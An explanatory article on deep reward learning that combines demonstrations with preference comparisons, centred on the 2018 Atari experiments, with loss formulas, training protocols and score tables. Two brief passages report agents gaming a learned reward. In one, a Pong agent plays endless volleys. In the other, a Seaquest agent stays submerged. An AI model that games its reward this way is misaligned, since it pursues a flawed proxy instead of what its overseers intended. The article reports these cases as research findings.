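# Combining demonstrations with preferences and rankings in deep reward learning

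## Learning a reward from demonstrations and from comparisons

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods for tasks whose goal is hard to write as a formula. People supply data about what they want, a neural network learns from the data to estimate numerically how good a piece of behaviour is, and a second program learns to behave in ways that raise the estimate. The data are mostly demonstrations and comparisons. A demonstration is a recording of someone or something performing the task. A comparison is a judgment that one of two pieces of behaviour is better, or that they are equal. Someone who cannot demonstrate the task can still give comparisons if they can recognise good behaviour, but each comparison carries very little information. Since 2018 researchers have built systems that use both kinds of data, aiming to reduce the number of comparisons needed and to train programs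 that outperform the demonstrator.

Much of this work uses Atari video games because each game keeps a score. Experimenters can hide the score from the learning program and then use it to check what the program has learned. In Breakout, for example, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of coloured bricks. The player earns points for each broken brick and loses a life when the ball falls past the paddle.

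### The agent and its reward

The agent is the program that plays the game. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017), the agent receives the last four frames of the screen, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and picks one of 18 actions. The emulator repeats that action for four frames, so the agent makes about 15 decisions a second. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes.

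In ordinary reinforcement learning, the game returns a number, the reward, after every decision. The agent adjusts its policy by trial and error to increase the return, which is the sum of rewards over a stretch of play. Later rewards usually count for less. With the discount factor of 0.99 common in Atari work, breaking a brick 100 decisions from now, or about seven seconds, counts for about 37% as much as breaking one immediately.

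In reward learning, the agent maximises the output of a reward model, a neural network that estimates the reward from what is on the screen. Experimenters use the game's score, the true reward, only for evaluation, and they black out the part of the screen that displays it.

### Behavioural cloning

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which needs no reward. It fits a policy by supervised learning, treating each recorded moment of play as a training example with the screen as the input and the player's action as the correct output. For the Atari agent in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) had nine games of Breakout played by an expert game tester, which give 10,475 such examples.

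When the clone plays by itself, a late move can leave the paddle slightly out of place, on a screen that the tester never produced. The recordings don't show what to do there, so the next action is more likely to be wrong too. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard account of how far these errors can compound. Suppose the clone errs with probability ε on the screens that the demonstrator would meet. Over T decisions there are T chances to make a first error, and each can cause mistakes in up to T later decisions, so the expected number of mistakes can reach T²ε. A Breakout game in the tester's recordings lasts a little over 1,000 decisions. At that length, an error rate of one in 10,000 means an average of about 0.1 mistakes per game if errors stay isolated, and up to about 100 if they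 compound.

Theorists have since disputed how general this penalty is. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth without further assumptions, even if it can consult the demonstrator during learning. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Foster, Block and Misra showed that the shortfall grows only linearly with the length of the task under assumptions that are often reasonable: the demonstrator follows one deterministic rule throughout, the network can represent that rule, and training uses the logarithmic loss. If the total reward also stays within a fixed range, the shortfall does not depend on length at all. In their tests on the Atari game BeamRider and on a simulated walking robot, longer episodes did not widen the gap between clone and demonstrator. But when actions are continuous, such as the torque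 on a robot's joint, errors can compound exponentially, and longer demonstrations do not prevent this, according to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025).

All these results measure the clone's distance from the demonstrator, whatever the growth rate. Foster and colleagues state that they do not assume the demonstrator is good. A perfect clone of the Breakout tester would only match the tester's score, and real clones fall short of that. Hester and colleagues trained clones on human play in 42 Atari games, and every clone scored worse than its demonstrator. In most games the network could not reproduce all the player's actions even on the recordings it had trained on, perhaps because people use information that is missing from the four frames the network sees. This seems to violate the assumption that the network can represent the demonstrator's rule. In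 the BeamRider and walking tests, by contrast, the demonstrators were trained programs.

The same recordings led to much better play when Hester and colleagues combined them with reinforcement learning on the true reward. The agent beat the demonstrator's worst score in 29 of the 42 games and the best score in 14. Weak demonstrations therefore need not limit an agent that has some measure of success other than resemblance to the demonstrator.

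### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to recover such a measure from the demonstrations themselves. It searches for a reward function under which the recorded play comes out as near-optimal, and a reinforcement learner then maximises that function. If $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the expected return of a policy π under a candidate reward $\hat r$, and $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy, the search is for an $\hat r$ such that, at least approximately,

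$$J_{\hat r}(\pi_E) \ge J_{\hat r}(\pi) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

A reward function has an advantage over behavioral cloning because it also scores screens the demonstrator never reached, so it can still guide the agent after a mistake.

As a definition of what the demonstrator wants, the condition is too weak in one respect and too strong in another. It is too weak because a reward of zero everywhere makes all policies equally good and so satisfies it. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) make this point in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, and add that ranking one demonstration above another is enough to rule out the zero reward. Without rankings, IRL methods need an extra rule for choosing among the many rewards that fit. Maximum entropy IRL, for instance, selects the reward whose policy is as random as the demonstrations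 allow.

The assumption that demonstrations are near-optimal is too strong because the demonstrator may not be skilled enough. Good Breakout players dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball gets behind it and clears bricks from above, but the tester in the nine recorded games did not. A reward that makes those games near-optimal cannot value tunnelling much above what the tester did instead, so an agent that maximises it gains little by tunnelling. Maximum entropy methods tolerate an occasional lapse, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge, but a fault repeated throughout the demonstrations ends up in the reward.

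An older exception is Syed and Schapire's 2008 proof that a learner can be guaranteed to outperform the demonstrator if it knows beforehand which features of a situation are good and which are bad. Their method also needs hand-designed features that combine linearly into the reward, and these are hard to provide when the input is raw pixels.

### Learning from comparisons

Learning a reward from comparisons doesn't require anyone to play well. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short clips of the agent's play and asked which was better. According to the abstract, their method "separates learning the goal from learning the behavior to achieve it", which cloning does not do. They used comparisons instead of numerical scores because people gave comparisons more consistently.

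Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the agent plays and updates its policy to increase the reward assigned by the current reward model. The second cuts clips of 25 decisions, about 1.7 seconds, from recent play and sends pairs of them to an annotator, who chooses the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The program discards "can't tell" answers. The third process refits the reward model to the accumulated answers. The refitted model changes what the agent pursues and therefore how it plays, so the next clips show the new behaviour.

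To choose which pairs to show annotators, the team trained three reward models on different resamplings of the data and picked the pairs on which the models disagreed most. The team called this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than picking at random. Ibarz and colleagues later went back to random selection.

The annotators were contractors with no special skill. They played each game for five minutes, read a sentence or two of guidance (for Breakout, to hit the ball with the paddle, break the blocks and keep the ball from falling off the bottom) and then took three to five seconds per comparison. They provided 5,500 labels for each of seven Atari games. About the first 500 compared clips from an untrained network, and the rest came in at a declining rate as training went on. Each label covers two clips of 25 decisions, so the annotators saw at most 275,000 of the 50 million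 decisions in a run, or 0.55%.

Christiano and colleagues compared these runs with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true score and with runs that used synthetic labels, which a program generates by checking which clip had the higher true score. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic labels were enough to match or nearly match training on the true score. On Seaquest and Q\*bert, the agent got near that level more slowly. On Space Invaders and Breakout, it never got near that level, and in Breakout it reached about 20 points, or 50 with enough labels.

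Agents trained on human labels mostly did about as well as agents trained on the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse, and often matched agents trained on 40% fewer synthetic labels. In Q\*bert, however, the agent trained on human labels never cleared the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human labels beat the one trained on the true score, because annotators rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car, while the game gives points only once the car is behind. The human results come from a single run per game, so small differences are weak evidence.

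With this method, a simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips and land upright, which would have been awkward to demonstrate. The training took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of one person's time.

The method depends on annotators continuing to provide labels throughout training. When they provided labels only at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the agent optimised that part. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless volleys. Behaviour that raises the modelled reward while the true reward stagnates or falls is usually called reward hacking.

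### From a label to a reward

An annotator's click contains no number, yet the agent needs a number for every decision. The link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the odds of preferring one clip to another grow exponentially with the difference in their summed rewards. For clips $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ with screens $o^1_t$ and $o^2_t$, the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the first is

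$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t)}.$$

Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

$$-\,y \log p - (1-y)\log(1-p).$$

Here p is the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the first clip, and y is 1 if they chose that clip, 0 if they chose the other, and ½ for a tie.

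If the current model assigns summed rewards of 2 and 1 to two Breakout clips, it predicts that the annotator will prefer the first with probability $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$ = 7.39/10.11 = 0.73. The loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if the annotator chooses the first clip and −log 0.27 = 1.31 if the annotator chooses the second. Training then raises the sum for the chosen clip and lowers the sum for the rejected one. The gradient on each sum is proportional to the probability the model gave to the wrong answer, which is 0.27 when the label agrees with the model's prediction and 0.73 when it doesn't, so the gradient is almost three times as large when they disagree. A tie moves the two sums closer together.

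Annotators also misclick. Under the plain formula, a single wrong label could give an enormous loss if the model strongly favored the other option, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any answer is random. The prediction becomes $0.9\hat P + 0.05$, which never falls below 0.05, so the loss on any one label is at most about 3.

A comparison label records only part of the annotator's opinion. The annotator judges a whole clip at once, so the label doesn't show which of the clip's 25 decisions deserved the credit, and the model can learn this only from many clips. The label also doesn't show how much better one clip is than the other. In an example from Ibarz and colleagues, a reward of 10 against 11 produces the same label as 10 against 100. The model can learn that 100 is far more than 11 only if the training data includes other pairs that link the two through values in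 between.

The labels also don't determine the reward's zero point or unit. Summed rewards of 102 and 101 for two clips give the same predicted probability that the annotator prefers the first, 0.73, as rewards of 2 and 1. Doubling the rewards to 4 and 2 raises the prediction to 0.88 but doesn't change the order of the clips, and if the annotator is perfectly consistent, the fit keeps improving as the scale increases. Reinforcement learning is sensitive to the scale of its rewards, so both teams rescaled the model's output on Atari to a standard deviation of 0.05, a value Ibarz and colleagues say they chose by experiment.

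### What demonstrations could add, and how to measure it

Ibarz and colleagues name two problems with using comparisons alone, and both are reasons to bring demonstrations back. One is poor coverage. An agent that starts from nothing explores more or less at random. In Breakout, its early clips will mostly show the paddle moving aimlessly while the ball drops, which gives an annotator little reason to prefer one clip to another. Parts of a game that the agent never reaches never appear in a clip, so the labels provide no information about them, however many are collected.

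Comparisons also provide information slowly. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that they yield only a few hundred bits per hour of human work. Their annotators made about 750 comparisons an hour, and each choice between two clips carries at most one bit, or less when the answer is predictable. A person playing the game makes 54,000 decisions an hour, each among 18 actions, which could in theory carry more than 200,000 bits. Nearly all of that is redundant, and it records what the player did rather than what they wanted, but the gap is large enough to make demonstrations look like an efficient use of human time.

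The first of two questions to ask of any system that combines demonstrations with comparisons is when the demonstrations reduce the number of comparisons the agent needs. The reduction can be measured in labels or in human hours. Counting labels means fixing a score and asking how many comparisons the agent needs to reach it with and without demonstrations, which ignores the time spent recording them. Counting hours adds the time spent playing to the time spent labelling. Ibarz and colleagues did this at rates of 750 labels and 54,000 recorded decisions an hour. At those rates, the nine Breakout games took under 12 minutes, enough time for about 145 labels, which is little compared with the nine hours needed for a full schedule of 6,800 labels. The tester's Q\*bert recordings took 84 minutes, enough time for about 1,050 labels, so a method that saved 1,000 comparisons there would have saved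 no time overall.

Neither count includes the difficulty of finding a good player, whereas an annotator needs only five minutes' practice. For Atari, the sums are small in any case. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

The second question is whether a learned reward can lead an agent to outperform the demonstrator, which can mean beating either the demonstrator's average score or their best. The tester's nine Breakout games averaged 38 points and ranged from 17 to 79, so an agent that averages 50 beats the average demonstration but not the best one. Beating the best score is the stricter test, and it gets stricter as the demonstrator records more games, because a single lucky game can raise the best score.

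Both meanings also depend on who is demonstrating. Brown and colleagues took their Breakout demonstrations from partly trained programs. These demonstrations averaged 14.5 points and the best scored 32, so the same 50 points would beat all of them. In Pong the human tester lost by eight points on average, so an agent can outplay this demonstrator and still lose the game.

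## How the 2018 Atari agent used demonstrations and comparisons

Ibarz and colleagues built their agent from two existing systems. They took the reward model and the comparisons from Christiano and colleagues, and trained the policy with deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD), which Hester and colleagues had developed for games with a known score. Combining the two creates a circular dependency, because DQfD needs a reward, the reward model needs labelled clips, and the clips have to come from a policy that can already play a little. To get around this, the training protocol pretrains the policy twice.

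### The training protocol

With the full schedule of labels, a run goes as follows:

1. An expert records between three and nine games.
2. The program trains the policy on the recordings for 20,000 batches of 32 decisions, mainly to copy the expert.
3. The policy plays, and the program cuts 500 random pairs of clips from its play.
4. The annotator labels the pairs. In some runs the program adds automatic labels, which need no annotator.
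5. The program trains the reward model on these labels for 50,000 batches of 16 pairs.
6. The program trains the policy on the recordings again, for 60,000 batches, this time with rewards from the reward model.
7. The agent plays 100,000 decisions and learns from the modelled reward as it goes. The annotator then labels clips from this play, and the program trains the reward model for another 6,250 batches. This step repeats 500 times, for 50 million decisions in all.

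The first pretraining gives the annotator some purposeful play to judge. The reward model is still untrained and outputs small random numbers, so the policy can learn little except how to imitate the expert. Once the annotator has labelled the first clips, the reward model can score every screen in the recordings. The second pretraining uses those scores, so the policy starts to learn which moments in the recordings are valuable as well as which actions the expert took.

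The annotator provided the other 6,300 labels at a rate that halved by 5 million decisions and ended at about an eleventh of its starting level. In most runs the annotator was a program that gave synthetic labels after every round. Human annotators worked through a backlog about every six hours, or 12 rounds, so the agent could make 1.2 million decisions before new labels corrected a fault in the reward model.

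### Q-values and the three-part loss

DQfD trains a neural network to estimate a Q-value for each of the 18 possible actions, given the current screen. The Q-value of an action is the discounted return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays as well as it can afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, except when it acts at random, which it does for 10% of decisions at first, falling to 1% over the first 100,000 decisions.

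Q-values on successive screens have to be consistent with each other. If action a on screen o earns the modelled reward $\hat r$ and leads to screen o′, then, leaving chance aside, the Bellman equation requires

$$Q(o,a) = \hat r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o',a'),$$

where γ is the discount factor of 0.99. Suppose a paddle movement in Breakout earns 0.1 and the best Q-value on the next screen is 2.0. The movement should then have a Q-value of 0.1 + 0.99 × 2.0 = 2.08. If the network outputs 1.9, the error is 0.18, and training reduces it. Over many such updates, the value of breaking a brick spreads back to the movements that led to it.

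The full loss has three parts:

$$J(Q) = J_{Q}(Q) + \lambda_2 J_E(Q) + \lambda_3 J_{L2}(Q).$$

The Q-learning term $J_Q$ measures the error in the Bellman equation, over one decision and over three. The large-margin term $J_E$ applies only to demonstrations and makes the agent imitate them. The last term penalises large network weights to keep the network from memorising a small set of demonstrations. The constants λ₂ and λ₃ set how much the last two terms count.

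The Q-learning term alone cannot produce imitation, because the recordings contain only the actions the expert took. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2018) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* that training on good play raises the Q-value of the demonstrated action but does not push the others down. The maximum in the Bellman equation makes this worse because it picks the action with the highest estimate, often one that nobody has tried, and the update passes that baseless value back to earlier screens. When Hester and colleagues removed the margin term, their agent started with much lower scores on Montezuma's Revenge and Q\*bert and improved more slowly.

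If the demonstrator took action $a_E$, the margin term is

$$J_E(Q) = \max_a \left[ Q(o,a) + \ell(a_E,a) \right] - Q(o,a_E),$$

where ℓ is 0 for the demonstrator's own action and 1 for every other action. Suppose the tester moved left, and the network gives left a Q-value of 2.0, right 1.8 and everything else less. Left is already ahead, but the loss is still (1.8 + 1) − 2.0 = 0.8. Training keeps raising left and lowering right until left leads every alternative by at least 1.

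The agent trains on batches drawn from a replay buffer, a store of past decisions. The buffer holds the agent's last million decisions and keeps the demonstrations for the whole run. The Breakout recordings make up about 1% of a full buffer and the Q\*bert recordings about 7%. The program draws decisions with large errors more often, and demonstrations get a bonus. If a demonstrated decision and one of the agent's own both have an error of 0.05, the bonus makes the demonstrated one about eight times as likely to be drawn.

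Hester and colleagues found that on the hardest games, such as Montezuma's Revenge, this sampling drew on the demonstrations more and more as training went on. They suggest that the demonstrations become more useful as the agent reaches new screens. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) instead proposes filling the buffer with a few runs of the pretrained policy and then training without the earlier data. But that method starts from a large recorded dataset, while Ibarz and colleagues had between 12 and 84 minutes of play per game and a reward that changed throughout the run.

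### What the margin term protects and what it costs

Each recorded screen has data only for the demonstrator's action, so only the agent's own experience on similar screens can counteract the margin term as it lowers the values of the other actions. The required lead is also large. The program scales the modelled reward to a standard deviation of 0.05, so a lead of 1 equals an extra standard deviation of reward on each of the next 22 decisions, or about a second and a half of play. In most games a single wrong move probably loses much less reward than that, because the agent can correct it on the next decision.

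This exaggeration helps when the demonstrator plays well. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player crosses rooms full of traps to collect keys and treasure, and hundreds of decisions can pass between rewards. Small errors in the Q-values could take the agent off the demonstrated route long before it collected anything, and the margin term keeps it on the route. But if the demonstrator plays badly, the margin term continues to lower the Q-values of better actions, even after the agent has discovered them.

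The scores that Hester and colleagues obtained with the true reward show both effects without the complication of a learned reward:

| Game | Demonstrator, worst to best | Agent with demonstrations | Agent without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 32,300 to 34,900 | 4,638 | 0.1 |
| Private Eye | 70,375 to 74,456 | 42,457 | 154 |
| Hero | 35,155 to 99,320 | 105,929 | 22,290 |
| Pong | −12 to 0 | 10.7 | 16.7 |
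| Enduro | 383 to 803 | 1,930 | 2,200 |

The two agents also differ in pretraining and weight penalties, so the gaps between their scores reflect more than the effect of the margin term. Still, demonstrations helped greatly in the first three games and lowered the agent's scores somewhat in Pong and Enduro, where the demonstrator was weak.

Even in those two games, the agent with demonstrations far outscored the demonstrator. The margin term acts only on recorded screens, and an agent that plays better than the recordings increasingly reaches screens unlike them. The term therefore slows improvement but does not set a firm limit on it. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Soft Expert Guidance* (2019) analyses a related penalty on the difference between the agent's behaviour and the demonstrator's. It proves that when the demonstrator is imperfect, training with this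 penalty can converge to a suboptimal policy. To address this, it lets the agent differ freely from the demonstrator up to a set tolerance. Gao and colleagues dropped the imitation term and used the rewards in the recordings to separate good moves from bad. In their experiments, DQfD was more sensitive to faulty demonstrations than their method.

### The reward model

The reward model takes the same four grey frames as the policy and outputs one number. It has four convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns, followed by a layer of 64 units. It does not receive the agent's action, because Ibarz and colleagues found that including it did not help.

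The main danger is overfitting, because a few thousand labels are not many for a network that learns from raw pixels. The program sets aside about 37% of the labels to test the model, and it penalises large weights more heavily when the loss on those labels exceeds the training loss by more than 50%. It also adds noise to the frames and penalises large predicted rewards. For the same purpose, the team adopted Christiano and colleagues' assumption that 10% of answers are random. A random answer is right half the time, so this implies an error rate of 5%. The human annotators actually made mistakes on 5% to 10% of their labels.

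The program rescales the reward model's output every 100,000 decisions. The scale also affects how strongly the agent imitates the demonstrator. Doubling the rewards would double the gaps between Q-values but leave the margin at 1, so the demonstrator's choices would count for less.

The replay buffer stores no rewards. The program computes them with the current reward model each time it draws a batch, so retraining the model immediately changes the rewards for all past experience, including the demonstrations.

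Ibarz and colleagues went back to choosing clips at random because choosing clips on which reward models disagreed worked no better and slowed the updates. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, later found that choosing by uncertainty worked better than the other methods it tested, so the 2018 result may not hold for other systems.

### Automatic labels

The program automatically labels demonstration clips as better than clips of the agent's early play. It takes both clips from each of the k pairs that the annotator receives at the start and matches each clip with a random one from the demonstration recordings. This adds 2k labels without human work. With k = 500, the program creates 1,000 labels, which would take an annotator an hour and 20 minutes.

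These automatic labels make up two-thirds of the data when the reward model first trains. They stay in the data for the whole run and still make up about 13% of it at the end. Christiano and colleagues kept only the latest 3,000 labels. Under that rule, the automatic labels would eventually have dropped out.

Automatic labels help most when the score barely distinguishes one clip from another. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, many pairs of clips contain no points, so the program that supplies synthetic labels marks them as ties. An automatic label still ranks the demonstration clip higher, even if it only shows the expert walking towards the next room. The reward model can then learn to assign reward to progress that comes before any points.

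The rule of always preferring the demonstrator's clip is wrong whenever the agent's clip is better. For example, a random clip from the Breakout recordings may show the tester missing the ball. Because every part of a demonstration counts as good, the reward model can also learn to reward the tester's habits as well as their skill. Ibarz and colleagues compare their labels to generative adversarial imitation learning, a form of IRL in which a network learns to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent earns reward when the network classifies its behaviour as the demonstrator's. They credit the annotators' comparisons with allowing their agent to surpass the demonstrator.

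### What each use of the demonstrations could save

Demonstrations enter the system as a starting policy, as permanent training data and as labels for the reward model.

Starting with a pretrained policy could reduce the number of labels used on aimless play. How much a clone improves on an untrained policy depends on the game. Hester and colleagues' clones averaged 43,048 points in Private Eye but only 3.5 in Breakout, where the tester averaged 38. Even a pretrained policy may therefore give an annotator little to judge in Breakout.

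Keeping the demonstrations as permanent training data mainly reduces how much the agent has to explore. They cannot replace labels, because they have no rewards until the reward model scores them. Once the reward model has learned that picking up a key is good, the Q-learning term can spread that value back along the demonstrated route, even if the agent has never reached the key. The agent should then reach the key sooner, and the annotator can judge clips from parts of the game that would otherwise never come up.

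Only the automatic labels replace an annotator's work directly, and one of them is worth at most one human label.

Ibarz and colleagues only partly separate these effects. They ran agents with and without automatic labels, but every agent had either both the starting policy and the permanent data or neither. Hester and colleagues, who trained with the true reward, offer some evidence that storing the demonstrations was not enough. On Montezuma's Revenge and Q\*bert, DQfD and the one earlier method with an imitation term did much better than the two earlier methods that only put demonstrations in the buffer.

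### Ideas that failed

Ibarz and colleagues also report what did not work, including several attempts to learn more from each label. The policy and the reward model both have to learn to interpret the screen from scratch, so the team tried sharing network weights between them, but this made training unstable. Starting the reward model from a network pretrained on photographs helped slightly in a few games. A semi-supervised method, which also learns from unlabelled screens, improved results little and made training less stable, perhaps because the reward can differ sharply between screens that look almost the same. Asking annotators to compare two demonstration clips should have covered more of the game, but it made no difference. The team also tried distributional reinforcement learning, which predicts the whole spread of possible returns and should depend less on the scale of the reward,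 but could not stabilise it.

The program accidentally blacked out the on-screen score slightly differently in the recordings than in the agent's own frames, and the agent's scores fell to zero in the games that depend most on demonstrations. A network that can distinguish recorded frames from live ones can satisfy the margin term on the recordings without reproducing the demonstrated behaviour in its own play. The team tried to make the agent more robust with noise and stronger regularisation, but both hurt performance significantly. The method therefore needs recordings that match live play very closely, which would be harder to achieve with a camera and a robot than with an emulator.

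Ibarz and colleagues gradually phased out the margin term during training because it can hold the agent back when the expert plays badly. Scores rose in Enduro, but in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they fell as the term shrank. In those two games, the learned reward alone could not sustain the demonstrated behaviour, so the agent still depended on imitation well after pretraining.

This dependence may come from the learned reward. In *Observe and Look Further*, Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) trained a successor to DQfD on the true reward. Demonstrations made up a fixed quarter of every batch, and the margin term applied only to the best recorded game. In tests on six games, including Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, removing the margin term made no significant difference, but removing all demonstrations severely hurt performance in the games with rare rewards. Pohlen and colleagues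 think the margin term mattered little because it covered only one recorded game. Another possible reason is that the true rewards in the recordings already mark the valuable moments, which a reward model trained on a few thousand labels does less reliably.

Phasing out the term on a fixed schedule treats good and bad demonstrations alike. *Bayesian Q-learning With Imperfect Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes a more selective rule from Nair and colleagues, in which the agent copies a demonstrated action only while it assigns that action a higher Q-value than the others. This would let the agent stop copying demonstrations on each screen in Enduro where it had found a better move. The rule could fail in Montezuma's Revenge, because Q-values based on a learned reward are least reliable early in training, when the agent most needs the demonstrations.

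## What demonstrations saved in the 2018 Atari experiments, and where they hurt

Ibarz and colleagues trained their agent on nine Atari games. Six come from earlier work by Christiano and colleagues: BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert and Seaquest. The team added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because agents rarely do well in them without demonstrations. They left out Space Invaders because they had no recordings of it.

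They compared four ways of training:

- imitation only, which clones the demonstrator and uses neither labels nor reinforcement learning
- comparisons only, with no demonstrations
- demonstrations and comparisons
- demonstrations, comparisons and automatic labels

Every run with reinforcement learning lasted 50 million decisions. The full schedule had 6,800 labels, and three shorter schedules had 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. Even the full schedule covered at most 340,000 decisions, or 0.7% of a run. Most runs used synthetic labels, and the team repeated each of these experiments three times. They also ran the agent with only 20% of the recordings, and with human annotators on the two longest schedules, once each.

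The table gives average scores. Both agents with a learned reward received the full schedule of synthetic labels. The scores for the clones and for the agent with the true reward come from Hester and colleagues, who used the same recordings.

| Game | Demonstrator, average (worst to best) | Clone | Comparisons only | Demonstrations, comparisons, automatic labels | Demonstrations and true reward |
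|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 (12,594 to 19,844) | 366 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 (17 to 79) | 3.5 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 (383 to 803) | 135 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 (35,155 to 99,320) | 5,903 | no gain from more labels | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 (32,300 to 34,900) | 576 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 (−12 to 0) | −20 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
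| Private Eye | 72,415 (70,375 to 74,456) | 43,048 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 (80,700 to 99,450) | 5,134 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 (56,510 to 101,120) | 196 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

The last column is only a rough comparison, because that agent received the true reward after every decision and trained for longer. Ibarz and colleagues argue that a fair test would show it the reward on only 1% of its decisions, and that it would then play very badly. One reviewer disagreed, in a review that NeurIPS (2018), a machine-learning conference, published with the paper. The reviewer wrote that synthetic labels come from the game's score, so the agent may simply be learning a copy of the true reward, which would make an agent trained on the true reward the right comparison. Compared with that agent, the agent trained on the learned reward did worse in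 seven games and better in Pong and Private Eye.

### Games in which demonstrations helped

Demonstrations helped greatly in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert. With comparisons only, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye on any schedule. It almost never reached a reward, so nearly all its clips had the same total reward and most labels were ties. In Hero, extra labels made no difference.

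With demonstrations, scores in all four games rose as the number of labels increased. In these games, demonstrations therefore replaced some comparisons and also made the remaining ones more useful, because they took the agent to places where a comparison could teach it something.

The agent also needed the automatic labels in Private Eye, where the player drives around a city catching suspects. Without them, the agent with demonstrations and comparisons did much worse than a plain clone, probably because a reward model trained mostly on ties gives the agent little reason to stay on the demonstrated route, so reinforcement learning undoes what it has copied. With the labels, the agent scored 52,000, about 9,000 more than the clone. The labels also raised scores in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge.

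Using just 20% of the demonstrations, usually a single game, already improved scores significantly, and using 50% brought them close to those with the full set. The NeurIPS reviewer also asked whether people's time would be better spent recording more games than labelling more clips, and these results partly answer that question. Since half the recordings worked about as well as all of them, more games by the same tester would probably have added little, while more labels were still raising scores in these four games.

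### Games in which they made no difference or did harm

In Pong, the agent learned to win with very few synthetic labels, with or without demonstrations. Demonstrations made no significant difference in BeamRider or Breakout either. The automatic labels lowered scores in Breakout because they rank the tester's play above the agent's, and the tester never tunnels behind the wall.

Demonstrations hurt most clearly in Enduro. The tester averaged 641 points and every trained agent beat that, but the agent with demonstrations and automatic labels scored 1,200, while the agent with comparisons alone scored 1,600. More labels raised the score only when there were no demonstrations. Another NeurIPS reviewer had worried that keeping poor demonstrations in the replay buffer could hurt the agent in this way.

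The agent played Seaquest badly with every kind of training, and demonstrations may have made its play slightly worse. The player steers a submarine, shoots enemies, picks up divers and must surface regularly for air. The agent never learned to surface. Ibarz and colleagues had hidden the end of each game from it and substituted a small penalty, which it could more than make up for by staying down and shooting. The comparisons also did not show how much more a full load of rescued divers is worth than a few hits. The tester's recordings contain over an hour of correct surfacing, but the agent still scored less than 1% of the tester's average.

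In some games, the comparisons-only agent was also weaker than an earlier one. Christiano and colleagues had trained their Atari agents with an actor-critic method, which adjusts the policy directly instead of estimating Q-values. Ibarz and colleagues switched to Q-learning for all their agents. Without demonstrations, scores rose from 20 to 100 in Breakout and from 0 to 1,600 in Enduro, but fell from 10,000 to 3,000 in BeamRider and from 13,000 to 5,800 in Q\*bert, even though the new agents had 6,800 labels and the old ones 5,500. In BeamRider, the older agent scored more than twice as much without demonstrations as the newer one did with them. In Q\*bert, it came within 1,000 points of the newer agent with demonstrations. Part of the apparent gain from demonstrations in Q\*bert may therefore come from making up for a reinforcement learning algorithm that suits the game less well.

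### Did demonstrations halve the human time?

Ibarz and colleagues write that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. At their rates of 750 labels and 54,000 recorded decisions an hour, the demonstrations took an average of 37 minutes per game to record, enough time to give about 470 labels. Halving the full schedule saves 3,400 labels, so demonstrations save much more time than they take in any game where they halve the number of labels needed.

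Q\*bert, in which the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its tiles, provides the best evidence for a saving:

| Training on Q\*bert | Hours recording | Hours labelling | Total hours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, 1,133 labels | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.9 | above 5,800 |
| Comparisons only, 3,400 labels | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 7,800 |
| Comparisons only, 6,800 labels | 0 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 5,800 |
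| Demonstrations, automatic labels, 6,800 labels | 1.4 | 9.1 | 10.5 | 14,000 |
| Actor-critic, comparisons only, 3,300 labels | 0 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 5,000 |
| Actor-critic, comparisons only, 5,500 labels | 0 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 13,000 |

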